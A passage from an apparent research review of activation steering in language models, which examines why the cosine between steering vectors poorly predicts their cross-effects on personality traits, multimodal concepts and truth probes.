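| Extraversion | 0.65 | −0.13 | 1 | 0.34 | −0.77 |
| Agreeableness | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1 | −0.96 |
| Neuroticism | −0.48 | −0.87 | −0.54 | −0.85 | 1 |

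The side effects average 0.69 in absolute value, even though every cosine between these vectors is zero, which ideally would make every side effect zero too. The desirable traits rise together and neuroticism falls, except that conscientiousness and extraversion lower each other.

This pattern could come from the model, or from a judge that rates any pleasant, fluent reply highly on every desirable trait. Steering did affect fluency. For openness, the original vectors gave fluency scores of 5.0 when steering toward the trait and 3.8 when steering away, while the strictly perpendicular vectors gave about 4.4 and 2.8. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

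*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier study with the same steering method, found that strictly separating the vectors weakened steering substantially, so it separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. It attributes the weakening to components that some traits share and that the model needs to write coherently.

The Big Five vectors are almost perpendicular in one of these studies and overlap strongly in others, so their independence can't depend only on the choice of traits. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the persona-vector recipe for both poles of each Big Five trait and found a positive cosine between *nervous* and *careless*. They suggest this is because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive or clumsy.

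### Why angles and effects differ

Side effects between perpendicular vectors are possible even in a simple linear model. For a small steering strength α, the score for concept j changes by approximately

α (gⱼ · vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the steering vector and gⱼ is the direction in which that score rises fastest. The cosine compares vᵢ with vⱼ instead. The vector vⱼ is a difference between average activations, whereas gⱼ depends on what the later layers do with an activation, and the two can point in different directions.

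Suppose the vector for trust is (1, 0), the vector for honesty is (0, 1), and the honesty score rises fastest along (0.5, 1). Steering with the trust vector then raises the honesty score half as much as steering with the honesty vector, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't change the direction in which the honesty score rises fastest.

Stronger steering adds non-linear effects. Layers rescale activations, so adding a large vector shrinks the other components. If an activation has length 10 and a warmth reading of 6, the ratio of warmth to length is 0.6. Adding a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to both the activation and the warmth direction leaves the reading at 6 but increases the activation's length to 14.1, so the ratio falls to 0.42. The model may then write less warmly, even though the added vector has no warmth component.

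The effects also depend on how far a score can still move. Feng and colleagues scored traits on a scale of 0 to 100 at steering strengths 0, 1 and 2. *Nervous* rose from 13 to 46 to 97, but *self-interested* rose only from 8 to 13 to 21, and *dependable* stayed at 93.5. A table of cross-effects measured at strength 1 would therefore differ from one measured at strength 2. The effects also depend on the layer. In Ha and colleagues' tests, steering at layer 15 raised the intended score in every case, while steering at the last layer was unstable.

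*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) looked for a geometric predictor of steering success across 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from using double spacing to imitating Marie Curie. The separation between the positive and negative examples used to build each vector had a correlation of −0.045 with how strongly the steered replies expressed the behavior. A sample of 50 behaviors is enough to rule out a strong correlation, but not one of 0.2. The paper describes separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which of the two failed to predict success. Separation is also a property of a single vector, so the result is not evidence about whether the angle between two vectors predicts side effects.

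Expression also rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the replies lost coherence. A researcher who steers with every vector at the same strength may therefore measure some at peak expression and others past it.

Vectors at the same angle to an ideal direction can have different effects. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that each text has its own best direction toward a concept, and that the part of a steering vector perpendicular to that direction can help or hinder the change. If two vectors of length 1 both have a cosine of 0.8 with the best direction, each has a perpendicular part of length 0.6. When those parts are opposite, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Their theory implies that one can estimate the size of the perpendicular part but not whether it will help with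 a given text.

### Text vectors that steer images

Experiments by Zeng and colleagues on models that produce both text and images provide evidence that the angle between two vectors carries some information about their effects. For each concept, they steered images with a vector built from sentences, and steered text with a vector built from images. They define recovery as the transferred vector's effect divided by the effect of the vector built from the same kind of material as the output. A language model judged whether each steered output had moved toward the intended pole, and its judgments agreed moderately well with people's (Cohen's kappa 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

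They then correlated recovery with the cosine between the text and image vectors. The rank correlation was 0.38, pooled over the three models and averaged over both directions of transfer. The table also gives correlations between the cosine and the transferred vector's effect before division.

| Model | Text to image: recovery | Text to image: effect alone | Image to text: recovery | Image to text: effect alone |
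|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | −0.27 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Liquid | −0.12 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Only UniAR's text-to-image correlation is high on both measures. The image-to-text correlations in Emu3.5 and Liquid fall sharply without the division, so they partly reflect how well the text vectors steer text. Each correlation uses 21 points, but these are seven concepts at three depths, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent points would.

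Results for individual concepts also show that vectors with a low cosine can have similar effects. In UniAR's middle layers, the text and image vectors for size have a cosine of −0.02, yet the text vector achieved 73 percent of the image vector's effect on images. The image vector achieved only 18 percent of the text vector's effect on text. The vectors for color had the highest cosine, 0.60, but the image vector achieved just 47 percent of the text vector's effect on text.

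This study compares two vectors for the same concept. A cross-effect table between concepts would also require testing, for example, whether the sentence vector for happiness makes the objects in an image larger.

### Transfer between truth datasets

Work on truth has tested the reading prediction most thoroughly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple true and false statements. In the 13B model, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds of statement shared a common direction. For statements about which country a city is in and their negations, the two directions were opposite in the 13B model's early layers, then became perpendicular and finally aligned in later layers.

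They explain this with two components, one for truth (t) and one for close association (c), such as that between Beijing and China. True statements about cities put associated names together, while true negated statements put unassociated names together. The truth vectors for the two datasets are then t + c and t − c. If t and c are perpendicular, the cosine between the vectors is

(|t|² − |c|²) / (|t|² + |c|²).

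The cosine rises from −1 to 1 as the truth component grows relative to the association component. When the two components are equally long, the cosine is 0, even though both vectors contain the same truth component and their sum, 2t, contains only that component. Consistent with this, probes trained on statements and their opposites together worked better on other datasets.

Later studies tested how well the angle predicts transfer. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on seven question sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correct answers from three benchmarks in five models and found no cosine above 0.31.

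Ying and colleagues' covariance-weighted cosine predicted transfer between truth probes far better than the ordinary one did. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other models, layers and subjects. For general language benchmarks, the weighted cosine explained 94 percent of the variation in transfer and the ordinary one only 6 percent. They also derived why the relationship is almost a straight line. Let s be the distance between the average readings of the two classes on the new data, divided by the readings' standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally large, the readings follow bell curves and the new task is easy for its own probe, then

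chance of ranking a true text above a false one = Φ(s/√2)

weighted cosine ≈ s / √(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 1 the chance is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line.

This result has two limits for concept vectors. The share explained in the truth datasets fell from 98 to 79 percent when the vector for the new data was a difference in means. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labeled texts for the new concept, and anyone who has those texts can test the transfer directly.

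### Reading, steering and similarity

A direction that detects a concept accurately may still be poor for steering the model's output. Marks and Tegmark added truth directions to the activations of false statements and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labeled them true as confidently as it labels true statements. With the city statements in the 13B model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77 and the direction given by the probe's weights scored 0.13, although both classified the test statements about equally well.

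Vectors built from different concepts can also have similar effects. A difference in means between likely and unlikely text, which contained no true or false statements, scored 0.70 for steering. Yet probes trained on the same text were worse than chance at classifying truth in some datasets. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood were strongly correlated in the statements they steered, so moving toward likely text could look like moving toward truth.

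Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along a direction trained on many kinds of truth together. This slightly reduced the model's preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions, even though such directions detect truth well. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased that preference on average. The general direction also included sycophancy, which may have worked against factual accuracy.

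Successful steering is evidence that a direction influences the output, especially if random vectors of the same length don't have the same effect, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, telling a model to be a cynical person lowered its score for acknowledging feelings by up to 0.74. Across all the personas, however, the three empathy vectors accounted for only about 3 percent of the squared change in activations. Much of the rest may reflect style rather than empathy, but a persona can evidently change empathy scores while moving the activations only a little along the vectors that steer those scores.

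Similar steering effects don't imply similar vectors either. The role vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced sycophancy almost as well as the targeted vector did, although they pointed in different directions from it. Vectors that are fairly close may have similar but not identical effects. The first principal component of Lu and colleagues' role vectors is fairly close to their Assistant axis, and steering with either had similar effects in most tests. In Qwen, however, steering with the component more often made the model invent human experiences, while steering with the axis more often gave it a mystical persona.

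Two vectors can also have a misleading cosine even when each steers as intended. Suppose the vectors for trust and honesty are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and the first coordinate only makes text more formal. Steering with the trust vector makes replies more trusting, and steering with the honesty vector makes them more honest. Neither vector affects the other's concept, but their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, entirely because they share the formality component.

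A cross-effect table would reveal this error, because both side effects would be zero, but it would not reveal a shared component that runs from bad to good, since that could raise trust and honesty together. The table should therefore include a good quality with little connection to either, such as punctuality. If the trust vector raises punctuality as much as honesty, with each increase measured relative to the effect of that concept's own vector, the side effect on honesty is not evidence of a special link with trust.
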